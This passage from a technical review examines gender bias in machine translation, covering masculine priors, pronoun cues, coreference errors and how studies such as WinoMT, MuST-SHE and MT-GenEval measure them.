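If a farmer is "she" in the English source but masculine in the Italian translation, and is also masculine when the source uses "they" instead, the error agrees with the model's prior. This agreement doesn't show whether the model did not use "she" at all or the prior outweighed it. In the simple model, every error agrees with the prior, because a cue that favors the correct gender can fail only when the prior favors the other gender more strongly. An error against the prior would be more informative, since it would suggest that the system had linked the pronoun to the wrong person or that its output was unstable.

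Comparing whole models raises the same difficulty. The next table shows a hypothetical model with five nouns, before and after each of two changes. A pair succeeds when the pronoun's effect is stronger than the noun's prior.

| Invented model | Priors for the five nouns | Strength of the pronoun | Masculine with "they" | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4, −2.5, −2.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 2 | 80% | 40% |
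| Weaker masculine default | −3, −1.5, −1.5, +0.5, +1.5 | 2 | 60% | 80% |
| Stronger response to the pronoun | −4, −2.5, −2.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 3 | 80% | 80% |

Weakening the default and strengthening the response to the pronoun both double MPA, but only weakening the default lowers the masculine share with "they". TowerInstruct has a higher MPA than TowerBase and a lower masculine share, so a weaker default could explain both results even if the response to the pronoun is no stronger. A weaker default combined with a stronger response would explain them equally well. The fall in Prior Bias is evidence that the default changed, but the rise in MPA is not separate evidence that the response to the pronoun changed.

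In the published figures, replacing "they" with "she" raised the share of feminine nouns by about 10 points in Llama 2 and TowerBase and by about 30 points in TowerInstruct, assuming the undetected rates are similar in the two sets. TowerInstruct may respond more strongly to "she", but a weaker default could also explain the larger increase. In the invented model, weakening the default alone doubles the increase from 20 points to 40, because the same pronoun effect is then enough to make more nouns feminine. Telling the two explanations apart requires the probabilities of both the masculine and feminine forms, not just the form the model produced.

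### Isolating the prior in speech translation

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the prior and the evidence separately in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a study of systems that translate recorded English speech into Spanish, French or Italian text. When a speaker says "I have become a student", only the voice gives any information about the speaker's gender, but the Italian for "become" is *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man.

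The researchers used MuST-SHE, a set of natural speech recordings that lists the correct and incorrect form of each gendered word, based on the gender the speaker identifies with. They left out articles and any word for which the system produced neither form. This left between 309 and 453 words, depending on the system and language.

The researchers compared encoder-decoder systems with two encoder designs. One is a Transformer model from 2020 that translates into all three languages, and the others are Conformer models from 2024, one for each language. All are small research systems, and the results may not carry over to large language models that accept speech. The researchers chose them because their developers had trained them on a single public dataset, MuST-C, which let the researchers compare the output with the training text.

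To isolate the decoder, the researchers replaced everything it normally receives from the encoder with zeros. It could then no longer draw on the recording, only on the words of the translation so far. They recorded the probability it gave to each form of the next gendered word and calculated its masculine preference:

p(masculine form) / (p(masculine form) + p(feminine form))

Unlike Prior Bias, this measure distinguishes a slight preference from an overwhelming one. The table gives the averages, along with the accuracy of the complete systems. The two "against" rows show how often a complete system produced the form to which its isolated decoder had assigned the lower probability.

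| | Transformer: Spanish / French / Italian | Conformer: Spanish / French / Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for women | 81% / 77% / 77% | 39% / 50% / 46% |
| Correct for men | 91% / 92% / 94% | 77% / 73% / 76% |
| Masculine preference of the isolated decoder | 0.76 / 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Feminine forms produced against that decoder | 74% / 78% / 70% | 48% / 52% / 53% |
| Masculine forms produced against that decoder | 7% / 4% / 5% | 28% / 24% / 23% |

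The Transformer had the stronger masculine preference but was also far more accurate for women. When it produced a feminine form, its decoder alone usually favoured the masculine. In one Italian example, the isolated decoder gave the masculine *diventato* a relative probability of 0.85, but with the recording restored, the system gave the feminine *diventata* 0.99. The log-odds of the feminine form rose from −1.7 to +4.6, so the recording contributed about 6.3.

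The Conformers' decoders had a weaker masculine preference than the Transformer's, but the complete Conformer systems followed it more closely. The correlation between the isolated decoder's preference and the complete system's was 0.62 to 0.65 for the Conformers, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer. The strength of the prior alone therefore doesn't show how many errors a system will make. Prior Bias likewise doesn't measure how well a model responds when a cue is present.

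The decoder isn't fully isolated from the speaker's voice, because it still has the earlier part of the translation, which the complete system produced with access to the voice. If that part contains a feminine adjective, the decoder has some information about the speaker. This may be partly why the Transformer decoder's masculine preference averaged 0.58 to 0.71 for words that the complete system made feminine, and 0.85 to 0.88 for words that it made masculine. A string of zeros is also an unusual input, and the decoder may not respond to it as it would to uninformative speech. However, earlier work on speech recognition found that this method performed about as well as more complicated ones.

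### How far training frequency explains the prior

A system that learned its priors by counting would favour whichever form of each word was more common in its training text. Conti and colleagues tested this by counting both forms of every gendered word in MuST-C. On average, the masculine accounted for 68% of occurrences in Spanish and Italian and 71% in French. The isolated Transformer decoder favoured the masculine more strongly than this in all three languages, so it had amplified the imbalance.

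The complete Transformer did not always produce the form that was more common in training. In Spanish, 173 of the 197 feminine forms it produced (87.8%) were rarer in training than their masculine counterparts. The figure was 85.5% in French and 92.1% in Italian. These percentages are high largely because the masculine was the more common form for about nine words in ten, so almost any feminine form would have been the rarer one.

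Regrouping the Spanish counts gives a better idea of how much the frequency of an individual word mattered.

| More common form in training | Feminine produced | Masculine produced | Share feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 24 | 22 | 52% |
| Masculine | 173 | 221 | 44% |

A system that always followed the counts would have produced 46 feminine forms instead of 197. The Transformer was only slightly more likely to use the feminine when that was the more common form. The difference was similarly small in Italian (48% versus 42%) and larger in French (58% versus 41%). All three comparisons are rough because few words were more common in the feminine. Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general preference for the masculine more than a separate preference for each word.

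This conclusion may not extend to occupations. Many of the words in the study are participles and adjectives like *diventata*, which have no obvious gender stereotype. The counts also include every use of a form, and in Romance languages a feminine adjective can describe a table as well as a woman, so the counts are an imperfect measure of how often the training text used each word for women and men.

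There is experimental evidence, from English rather than translation, that the wording of training text affects language models' stereotypes about jobs. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained two versions of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from an early point in their training. In documents that mentioned selected occupations, they changed the pronouns to the less stereotypical gender. They then asked the models whom the pronouns in WinoBias sentences referred to.

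The change narrowed the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. Because the researchers altered the text, the result is evidence of causation. The pronoun and the occupation had to appear in the same document but didn't have to refer to the same person, so even loose associations seem to contribute. The experiment covered a short stretch of training, and Nadkarni and colleagues don't claim these associations are the only source of the bias.

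### How the voice affects the gendered word

Conti and colleagues also investigated which parts of the recording affected the gender of the translation. They divided each spectrogram, a picture of how much sound there is at each frequency and moment, into small regions. They hid regions at random and scored each one by the effect on the two forms' probabilities. To check the scores, they hid the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of the picture and ran the system again. This reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of cases, and they focused on those cases because the regions had been shown to affect the result.

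In the Transformer, the highest-scoring word was often "I", which came first in 38% of the reversed cases in Spanish, 36% in French and 46% in Italian. Including related words such as "I'm", "my" and "myself" raised the figures to between 43% and 54%. These words came first less often across all cases (33% to 42%), which suggests that they matter for gender and are not simply common in this kind of sentence.

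"I" has no gender, but a recording of it contains the speaker's voice. The model seems to use "I" much as a text system uses "she", to connect a gendered word with information about the person it describes. In the less accurate Conformers, "I" and related words came first in only 15% to 20% of the reversed cases. This fits the idea that the connection improves accuracy, but the systems also differ in other ways.

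The highest scores were in the range of the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels and also vary between speakers. Pitch was therefore not the main source of information, but it may still contribute, since nearly all the reversals involved hiding at least some of the pitch range.

Hiding parts of the recording also affected feminine forms more than masculine ones. In Spanish, it reversed the gender of 60.8% of the Transformer's feminine forms but only 19.2% of its masculine forms, and the difference was similar in French and Italian. We would expect this pattern from a masculine default, since the model would need evidence from the recording to produce a feminine form but could often produce a masculine one without it.

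### Why a voice is contestable evidence

Like a first name, a speaker's voice makes one gender more likely but doesn't establish it as an explicit gender cue would. Listeners mistake some women's voices for men's and some men's voices for women's. A system that relies on voice may misgender these speakers, and for transgender and non-binary speakers in particular, it treats a physical characteristic as if it determined their gender.

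For this reason, Conti and colleagues don't recommend that systems infer gender from the voice, even though this raises their scores on MuST-SHE. They suggest that the right behaviour may depend on the setting and the user's wishes, and mention alternatives such as a gender-neutral translation or letting speakers state their gender. The study shows that information in the source can overcome a strong prior, but not that a system should let every such cue decide the gender.

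### Ambiguous text beyond WinoMT

Rescigno and colleagues examined how systems translate ordinary language rather than WinoMT's artificial sentences. They applied the ConGA guidelines to English sentences from a collection derived from MuST-SHE, and to Italian translations of them by TowerInstruct and mBART. A linguist marked each mention of a person in English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and marked gender in the Italian only where the grammar showed it. Of the 1,559 English tags, 909 were "ambiguous".

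Each model gave a visible gender to 250 ambiguous people. TowerInstruct made 215 masculine (86.0%) and 35 feminine, and mBART made 221 masculine (88.4%) and 29 feminine. Many other people had no matching tag in the Italian, often because Italian had dropped the pronoun, so these figures, like Prior Bias, don't account for translations that avoid gender.

TowerInstruct's share was 86.0% here but 75.2% on the "they" sentences, so a model's default depends on the text used to measure it. About half of WinoMT's occupations are stereotypically female, which gives a model more opportunities to use feminine forms. Many people in the ConGA sentences are identified only as "I", "you" or "they", with no job to suggest a gender, so the result is better evidence of a general masculine default than of occupational stereotypes.

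The default can change even within a sentence. When translating "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct made "you" feminine in the first half (*asciutta*) and masculine in the second (*il bravo*).

When the English did specify the gender, outright contradictions were less common, and most used a masculine form for a woman or women. TowerInstruct made this error 8 times and never made the reverse one. mBART made it 25 times and the reverse error twice.

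Translating from Basque avoids the question of what "they" means, because Basque has no separate words for "he" and "she". *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* describes a Basque version of WinoMT with 1,827 sentences. The original pairs differed only in their pronouns, so many became identical in Basque, and the researchers removed the duplicates. They translated the rest into Spanish with 15 systems and into French with 14, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both leading language models in 2025.

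For each occupation, the researchers compared the share of feminine translations with the share of women in that job in the Basque Country. GPT-5 had the highest correlation in Spanish, at 0.487, and NLLB-200 had the highest in French, at 0.430. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 0.191 in Spanish, and the smallest Llama model 0.066. Even at the highest correlation, the share of women in each job accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in feminine translations between occupations (0.487² = 0.24).

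A correlation is useful for detecting stereotypes but can't reveal a general default. If a system cut the feminine share of every occupation by the same number of points, the correlation would stay the same. The researchers therefore also used a measure called GRAPE, which compares how often a system produces a gender with how common that gender is in the job:

GRAPE = share produced / share in the workforce − 1

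A score of 0 means that the two shares match, and a score of 1 means that the system produces the gender twice as often as expected. Every system overused the masculine. The most extreme case was "housekeeper", a job in which women hold 96.5% of positions. Its masculine score in Spanish was 23.4, so systems used the masculine in about 85% of translations, about 24 times men's 3.5% share of the job. By the same calculation, about 93% of translations of "receptionist" and 95% of translations of "hairdresser" were masculine, although women hold more than 85% of positions in each job.

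Scores this high are possible only in jobs with few men. If men held 90% of a job, a system that always used the masculine would score 0.11. GRAPE therefore exaggerates the contrast between occupations, but the underlying shares clearly show the default.

"Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated as feminine more often than masculine. Its feminine score was 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French, so the systems somewhat exaggerated the share of women. The stereotype was strong enough to outweigh the masculine default for nurses, but usually not for housekeepers, receptionists or hairdressers.

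## Applying the cue to the right person

A translation system can respond to "she" and still apply the pronoun's gender to the wrong person. WinoMT opens with the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". "She" refers to the developer, so a Spanish translation should have *la desarrolladora*, but the English does not specify the designer's gender. A system that gives both people the pronoun's gender gets perfect scores on accuracy and MPA.

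### Scoring the second person

To detect this shortcut, Saunders and colleagues extended WinoMT in 2020 to also identify the gender of the second person, here the designer. Their measure, L2, is the share of sentences in which the second person's noun has the same gender as the pronoun.

Even a good system won't have an L2 of zero. If it makes every designer masculine, the noun still matches the pronoun in the half of the sentences that contain "he". More generally, suppose a system copies the pronoun's gender to the second person in a share *s* of sentences and ignores the pronoun in the rest. With equal numbers of "he" and "she", and nouns that always show their gender,

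L2 = s + (1 − s) / 2 = 50% + s / 2

A one-point rise in L2 therefore means that the system copies in about two more sentences per hundred. Saunders and colleagues report the change in L2 compared with an unmodified system, because other factors can affect the starting level.

The researchers briefly trained an English-German and an English-Spanish system further on a few hundred invented sentences, such as "the trainer finished his work", with equal numbers of men and women. In some versions of this training data, a tag after the noun marked the person as masculine or feminine. When testing systems trained on tagged sentences, the researchers also tagged the person the pronoun refers to in each WinoMT sentence, using the correct answer. The retrained systems could change only the gender of words in the original system's translation, which kept general quality almost constant.

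| Extra training sentences | German accuracy | Change in L2 | Spanish accuracy | Change in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| One person, with "his" or "her" | 82.3% | +27.4 | 66.3% | +29.7 |
| One person, with "his" or "her" and a tag | 81.7% | +26.6 | 69.0% | +26.4 |
| One person, with a tag only | 84.1% | +24.2 | 70.9% | +13.2 |
| Two people with different tags | 77.4% | +1.1 | 80.6% | +0.3 |
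| Two people with different tags, as a bare list | 80.6% | +2.0 | 83.1% | +8.7 |

Training on untagged one-person sentences raised German accuracy by 22.2 points, but L2 rose by 27.4. By the formula, the system copied the pronoun's gender to the second person in roughly 55 more sentences per hundred. The gain is partly spurious because the system became more responsive to "she" without getting better at identifying whom the pronoun referred to. The extra responsiveness would be a real improvement in a text about one person, but in a text about two people it corrects one noun and may make the other wrong.

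Systems retrained on sentences containing "his" or "her" gave the pronoun's gender to the other person in the sentence more often than to the person it described. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the systems had learned to inflect the noun for whoever came first, since each training sentence had only one person. In WinoMT, the other person comes first in about two thirds of the sentences. Even a gender tag directly after the right noun often changed the gender of the other noun too.

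Training sentences with two people of different genders largely solved this problem. German accuracy reached only 77.4%, but L2 barely changed, so almost all of the improvement was in the right noun. However, these systems had learned to follow a tag, not to interpret a pronoun. Without tags in the test sentences, their accuracy was 57.5% in German and 47.9% in Spanish, slightly worse than before the extra training.

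The researchers then had RoBERTa, a language model tuned to resolve pronouns, place the tags instead. Its tags agreed with the human ones for 84% of the sentences. Accuracy was 79.9% in German and 77.7% in Spanish, and L2 rose by 3.7 and 6.4 points respectively, so one program can find the right person and another can inflect the noun.

A later training method, gender-aware contrastive learning, had the same side effect on a larger scale. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2024) compared a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 with and without this training, scoring both people in each WinoMT sentence. The same group had proposed the method in 2023 to make translations follow gender cues. In Spanish, accuracy for the person the pronoun describes rose from 72.0% to 91.2%. But the share of translations that gave the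 other person the opposite gender to the pronoun's fell from 34.0% to 3.0%.

A system that ignored the pronoun would score about 50% on that second measure, since half of its choices would be the opposite by chance. The original score of 34.0% is only weak evidence of copying, because some of the second people are called only "someone" and others are described by nouns that don't show gender. A score of 3.0% is much harder to explain without copying. The equivalent scores after training were 7.8% in French and 7.3% in Italian.

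### Three ways to get the noun wrong

Suppose a system translates the developer in the first example as the masculine *el desarrollador*. There are three possible causes:

- **Wrong link:** the system connected "she" with the designer.
- **Unused link:** it connected "she" with the developer but did not use this when choosing the form of the noun.
- **Outweighed link:** the connection did make the feminine more likely, but the masculine prior for "developer" was stronger.

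The translation looks the same in all three cases, but related sentences can help to tell them apart.

| Test | Wrong link | Unused link | Outweighed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change "she" to "he" and check both nouns | only the designer changes | neither changes | neither changes |
| Use a sentence with one person, such as "The developer blamed herself" | developer correct | developer wrong | developer wrong |
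| Replace "developer" with a noun that has a weak prior | noun ignores the pronoun | noun ignores the pronoun | noun follows the pronoun |

These predictions hold only if the second person's occupation also has a weak prior. If the system makes every designer masculine, for example, changing the pronoun won't reveal a wrong link. A system that gives everyone the pronoun's gender will pass the second and third tests but fail the first, because both nouns will change. Researchers can use probabilities to distinguish more directly between a link the system doesn't use and one that a prior outweighs. They can also measure the attention from the second person's noun to the pronoun.

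Linking the cue to the wrong person cannot explain all gender errors. Renduchintala and Williams found many errors in sentences such as "That engineer is my sister", where the cue can describe only one person.

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) found a similar problem in newer models. The study used 360 short English texts, each about one person, such as an architect who thinks "her day was going well" and then discusses "her career trajectory". Native speakers read the translations and counted the people in them. If a translation makes the architect a woman in one sentence and a man in the next, the reader counts two people.

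| Model | Arabic | Russian | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75.0% | 80.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.2% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 76.9% | 80.6% | 77.8% |

The table shows how often readers counted one person. EuroLLM scored highest in all three languages on an automatic measure of general translation quality, yet readers miscounted the people in about a fifth of its translations. Some of the failures, especially Llama's, were translations too ungrammatical to interpret. The test also misses consistent errors. A system that made the architect a man throughout would pass, because the reader would still count one person.

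*Translate With Care* (2025), a test of translation from genderless languages into English, sorts its sentences by what makes them difficult. It separates those that require reasoning about whom a pronoun refers to from those in which a stereotype might influence the choice of pronoun.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) labels features of WinoMT sentences that could mislead a system about whom the pronoun refers to, such as whether the occupation noun is the subject of the sentence or the noun closest to the pronoun. About 10% of the sentences also have a verb that leads readers to expect a particular person next. After "call … because", for instance, readers expect to hear about the caller.

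If errors were concentrated in sentences where these features point to the wrong person, a likely cause would be that the model links the pronoun to that person. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that most of the features affected how much a model's translations varied, but this variation does not show whom the model linked the pronoun to. The labels are therefore more useful for designing a test than for explaining the errors found so far.

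### Asking for the gender first

One possible remedy is to make a language model work out whom the pronoun refers to before it translates. Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-2-7B-chat in *The power of Prompts*. The table shows the model's accuracy on WinoMT with different prompts, each containing five example translations.

| Contents of the prompt | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
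| Ordinary examples | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| Examples with gendered words, plus an explanation of gender bias | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Invented examples resembling WinoMT sentences | 46.6% | 49.8% |
| The same invented examples with detailed reasoning | 55.2% | 60.6% |
| The same invented examples with short reasoning | 58.8% | 65.0% |

The invented examples included many women and many people in jobs that contradict the stereotype. The examples alone did not help, so the improvement came from the reasoning. In Spanish, the short version also reduced the stereotype gap from 32.0 to 22.1 points.

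The researchers found the best prompt by trial and error on WinoMT itself, so the measured gain is probably somewhat inflated, although bias also fell on two other test sets. Even with this prompt, the model was less accurate in Spanish than Google Translate (70.9%), and its general translation quality fell slightly. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because Llama 2 is far behind current models.

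The gain shows that the model could produce the right form for some of the nouns it had previously got wrong, but it fits three explanations of those errors. The model may have already linked "she" to the right person but failed to use that link when translating. It may have made the wrong link, which reasoning in writing then corrected. Or a prior may have outweighed the pronoun, and the reasoning could have overcome it by stating the person's gender a second time just before the translation.

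Researchers could compare the model's written answer with its original translation. If the answer identifies the right person but the translation made the noun masculine, a wrong link becomes a less likely explanation, though the model may have made the correct link only when asked. Researchers would also need to score the gender the model gives the second person, since the reasoning could simply encourage it to give everyone the pronoun's gender. The WinoMT scores that Sant and colleagues report don't cover the second person.

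In *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to identify whether a given person was male or female in sentences from WinoBias, one of the two sources of WinoMT. It was right 99.34% of the time. The researchers then gave its answers to five other language models, either as a tag, such as "carpenter (female)", or as an instruction to use the feminine form.

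Supplying gender information raised most scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, but by no more than 1.3 points. The largest gain was for Qwen 2.5 72B in Portuguese, from 83.27 to 84.57. When the researchers told the same model to use the wrong gender, its score fell to 80.45, so the information did affect the translations. Llama 3.3 70B, as judge, also preferred the translations made with gender information, by 18 to 40 percentage points. But the same model had supplied the genders, and the study doesn't report how many nouns had the right gender.

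The 99.34% is also weaker evidence of coreference than it looks. The questions were about people whose gender a pronoun settles, and the only possible answers were "male" and "female", so a model that gave every person the gender of the pronoun in the sentence would get a perfect score. WinoMT accuracy also fails to detect this shortcut. A better question would be whom the pronoun refers to, or what the text reveals about the second person, with "unknown" as a possible answer.

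Lee and colleagues came closer to separating the causes by telling ChatGPT 3.5 the genders directly. They always gave the second person the opposite gender from the pronoun's. The table shows accuracy for the person the pronoun refers to.

| Information in the prompt | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 58.0% | 49.6% |
| Second person's gender only | 39.2% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
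| Both people's genders | 84.3% | 76.9% | 63.2% |

Stating both people's genders in the prompt reduced errors by 58% in Spanish but only 27% in Italian. The model then no longer has to interpret the pronoun, so the remaining errors can't come from failing to work out who "she" is. Some may come from nouns whose gender the software couldn't detect, and others may reflect a strong prior or interference from the other person's gender.

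The middle row shows clear evidence of such interference. For instance, telling the model only the designer's gender made it less accurate about the developer, even though the English still contained the pronoun. Accuracy fell by 12.6 to 23.2 points. An instruction can therefore affect the wrong person, just as a pronoun can.

### Cues in an earlier sentence

In ordinary text, the cue and the occupation noun are often in different sentences. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde et al., 2022) presents a test set that includes 1,100 such cases from Wikipedia. In one, the earlier sentence is "Paul intervenes and overpowers him, but he wriggles free", and the sentence to translate describes a car running over "the librarian". Only the earlier sentence shows that the librarian is a man.

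Each sentence to translate mentions exactly one person and contains no gendered words or common first names. The person's profession is stereotypically female in 300 cases, stereotypically male in 300 and neutral in 500, with equal numbers of women and men in each group.

Professional translators judged the output of three commercial systems on 600 of these cases in eight languages. Accuracy ranged from 50.5% in Arabic to 61.3% in Hindi, not far above the 50% that a system would get by always choosing the same gender. Human translations scored between 91.4% and 98.3%, so the context provides the needed information.

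Currey and colleagues also trained their own models, with and without earlier sentences as context. Context raised accuracy from 66.7% to 73.6% in German, from 66.1% to 69.3% in French and from 62.5% to 65.0% in Russian. The models without context scored well above 50% although they never saw the cue. Currey and colleagues suggest this is because other words in the sentence correlate with gender. The automatic scoring also counts a translation as correct if it avoids words of the wrong gender. The improvement from context is therefore better evidence of cue use than the final score.

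Gete and Etchegoyhen examined where this improvement comes from in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* They trained German and French systems with and without one preceding sentence as context. For each MT-GenEval case, they checked whether the system gave the correct translation a higher probability than a version with the other gender. Context raised overall accuracy from 54.2% to 69.3% in German and from 53.4% to 69.2% in French.

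| Person and usual gender of the profession | German, no context | German, context | French, no context | French, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, female profession | 17.3% | 56.0% | 21.3% | 49.3% |
| Woman, male profession | 18.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% | 30.9% |
| Man, female profession | 88.7% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| Man, male profession | 97.3% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Almost all the improvement was for women, and it was larger for women in stereotypically female professions. Gete and Etchegoyhen conclude that context reduces the masculine default while maintaining or increasing the effect of stereotypes. The German results clearly support this, since the two groups of women started out level and ended 16 points apart. The French results are less clear, because although the gap grew from 12.6 to 18.5 points, accuracy more than tripled for women in male professions and only slightly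 more than doubled for those in female ones. A cue that is equally strong for every noun will still change more outcomes where the opposing prior is weak.

The systems did even worse at producing translations than at comparing two. With context, the German system used a correct feminine form and no wrong one for only 22.9% of the women, up from 4.9% without it. It still used a masculine form for 47.8% of them.

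In Gete and Etchegoyhen's Basque-to-Spanish test on parliamentary text, accuracy for feminine cases fell from 10% to 2% when they added context that contained no information about gender. When they replaced this context with equally uninformative sentences from TED talks, accuracy was 12%. The parliamentary context had probably strengthened the system's association between politics and masculine forms. A test of cues across sentences therefore needs a control with uninformative context on the same subject. Otherwise, a change caused by the topic could be mistaken for use of the cue.

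Large language models have done better on MT-GenEval. Lee and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 both sentences and measured how often its gendered words were correct. It was right for at least 97% of the masculine words in every language, but its accuracy on feminine words varied with the prompt.

| Prompt | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation request only | 86.2% | 81.4% | 68.7% |
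| With example translations | 85.8% | 86.5% | 72.7% |
| With examples that first infer the gender | 90.4% | 88.0% | 76.3% |
| Translation request that states the gender | 94.4% | 89.7% | 81.2% |

Having the model infer the gender first raised its scores with ordinary examples by an average of 3.2 points. The model did better still when the prompt stated the gender, so some of its errors came from failing to find the cue. But even with the gender stated, nearly a fifth of the feminine words in Italian were wrong. The scores leave out the 28% to 41% of gendered words for which the model used neither expected form, so they may be too high.

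MT-GenEval can't show whether a system applies the cue to the right person, because the sentence to translate mentions only one person. The version of NLLB-200 trained with gender-aware contrastive learning got 97.0% of the feminine words right in Spanish, more than ChatGPT did when it was told the gender. Yet the same system gave nearly everyone in WinoMT the pronoun's gender.

### Following a person or repeating a pronoun

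A test of whether a model can keep track of a person must include a second person whom the model could confuse with the first. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) is such a test for German. It does not involve translation, but its design distinguishes between choosing a pronoun by keeping track of the person, by repeating a recent pronoun and by guessing from a stereotype.

Each example introduces someone by occupation, such as *die Tierärztin* ("the vet", feminine), and refers to them with a pronoun. Zero to five sentences about another person, who has a different pronoun, come next. The final sentence returns to the vet and leaves a gap: "The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends." The model chooses between the German for "he", the German for "she" and two newer gender-neutral pronouns, *xier* and *en*. The option with the highest probability counts as its answer. People filled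 the gap correctly in all 600 examples they checked.

The researchers tested seven language models. Given only the final sentence, the models almost always chose "he" after a masculine noun and "she" after a feminine one. The German noun and article were enough to determine the pronoun. But accuracy fell sharply when sentences about another person came first, even though the final sentence still contained *die Tierärztin* ("the female vet").

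Most of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun. With one intervening sentence, these made up 57% to 86% of each model's errors, compared with the 33% we would expect if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong pronouns. The models favour "he" and "she" over the newer pronouns, so 33% is only a rough baseline. Stereotypes seem to have mattered less. Accuracy for "he" and "she" was similar overall, and a model's pronoun preferences for particular occupations varied from one grammatical case to another.

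The same models chose correctly when nothing came before the final sentence, so their failures came from interference by the other person's pronoun, rather than from a missing cue or an inability to use it. Translation systems may behave differently, and none of the seven models was designed to reason before answering. But the same method would work for translation into Spanish or Italian. Placing a sentence about a man between "she" and "the mechanic" would show whether a system still identifies which of the two people is the mechanic.

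## Probabilities: cues that are used but outweighed

A finished translation shows which form a model produced, but not how probable the other form was. When a system writes *il meccanico* for a mechanic called "she", it may have given *la meccanica* a probability of 40% or almost zero. Researchers who have access to the probabilities can check whether "she" made the feminine more likely even when the output stayed masculine.

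### Estimating the weight of a cue

The method compares a translation that contains *il meccanico* with a second version that contains *la meccanica* and differs only in the words that show the mechanic's gender. The model gives a probability for each token in a version, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole version. Repeating this with "he", "they" and "she" in the English sentence gives three pairs of probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented.

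| Pronoun in the source | *il meccanico* | *la meccanica* | Log-odds of the feminine | Log-odds if the model ignored the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 60% | 0.4% | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| they | 60% | 3% | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| she | 44% | 16% | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The remaining probability belongs to other wordings, such as *il tecnico*. The log-odds compare only the two forms shown, so for "she" they are ln(16/44), or about −1.0.

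If "they" is neutral, its row gives the prior, −3.0. Subtracting the prior from the "she" row gives the weight of "she":

weight of "she" = −1.0 − (−3.0) = +2.0

By the same method, the weight of "he" is −2.0. The model responds equally strongly to both pronouns, yet it prefers *il meccanico* in all three rows, so the pair would fail on MPA. The pair would also fail with the model in the last column, but that model's weights are zero.

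"They" may carry information of its own, so it is safer to subtract the "he" row from the "she" row. The difference, 4.0, is the combined weight of the two pronouns and doesn't depend on "they". It applies only to this noun in this sentence, so a test would need to average over many nouns.

No published study appears to have calculated cue weights in this way for gender in text translation. Conti and colleagues came close for speech by comparing a decoder's preference with and without the recording. For text, Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared the probabilities an OPUS-MT model gave *el* and *la* in the Spanish translation of a sentence about a protester. In their early tests, models often split the probability more evenly when the pronoun specified the gender than when it was "they". A feminine pronoun that partly offset a strong masculine prior would have this effect.

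### Ranking two prepared translations

Researchers have long used a simpler test, called contrastive scoring. They give a model one source sentence with a correct translation and an altered copy that contains a single error. The model passes if it gives the correct version the higher score, which is usually the average log-probability per token:

score(Y | X) = (1 / |Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

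Here X is the source, Y is the translation and |Y| is its number of tokens. Averaging over tokens keeps long translations from scoring lower merely because they are long. Log-odds require the sum instead, because the two versions may have different numbers of tokens.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) still uses this method, applying it to pronouns in German and French. It also converts a test that originally checked models' own translations into a ranking test.

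*Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) found that many systems trained on whole documents ranked the right pronoun first almost every time but often failed to produce it when translating. The paper recommends having the model translate the source, then checking that the output contains the right word and none of the wrong ones.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, investigated why the two can differ. They tested English-German systems for two errors that such systems almost never make: replacing a noun with *Ding* ("thing") and using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative. A sound test should give every system a score close to 100% on these. For comparison, they also tested for dropping the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause, which are errors that systems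 do make.

The researchers trained three large models and a smaller "student" of each. The students learned from the large models' translations instead of human ones, a method known as knowledge distillation. The table shows how often the models preferred the correct version, first for pairs built from human translations and then for pairs built from the output of commercial systems.

| Error in the altered version | Large, human text | Distilled, human text | Large, machine text | Distilled, machine text |
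|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced with *Ding* | 99.1% | 94.7% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Genitive instead of dative | 95.4% | 91.2% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Missing *un-* | 94.0% | 78.3% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | 75.5% | 71.3% | 87.7% | 86.3% |

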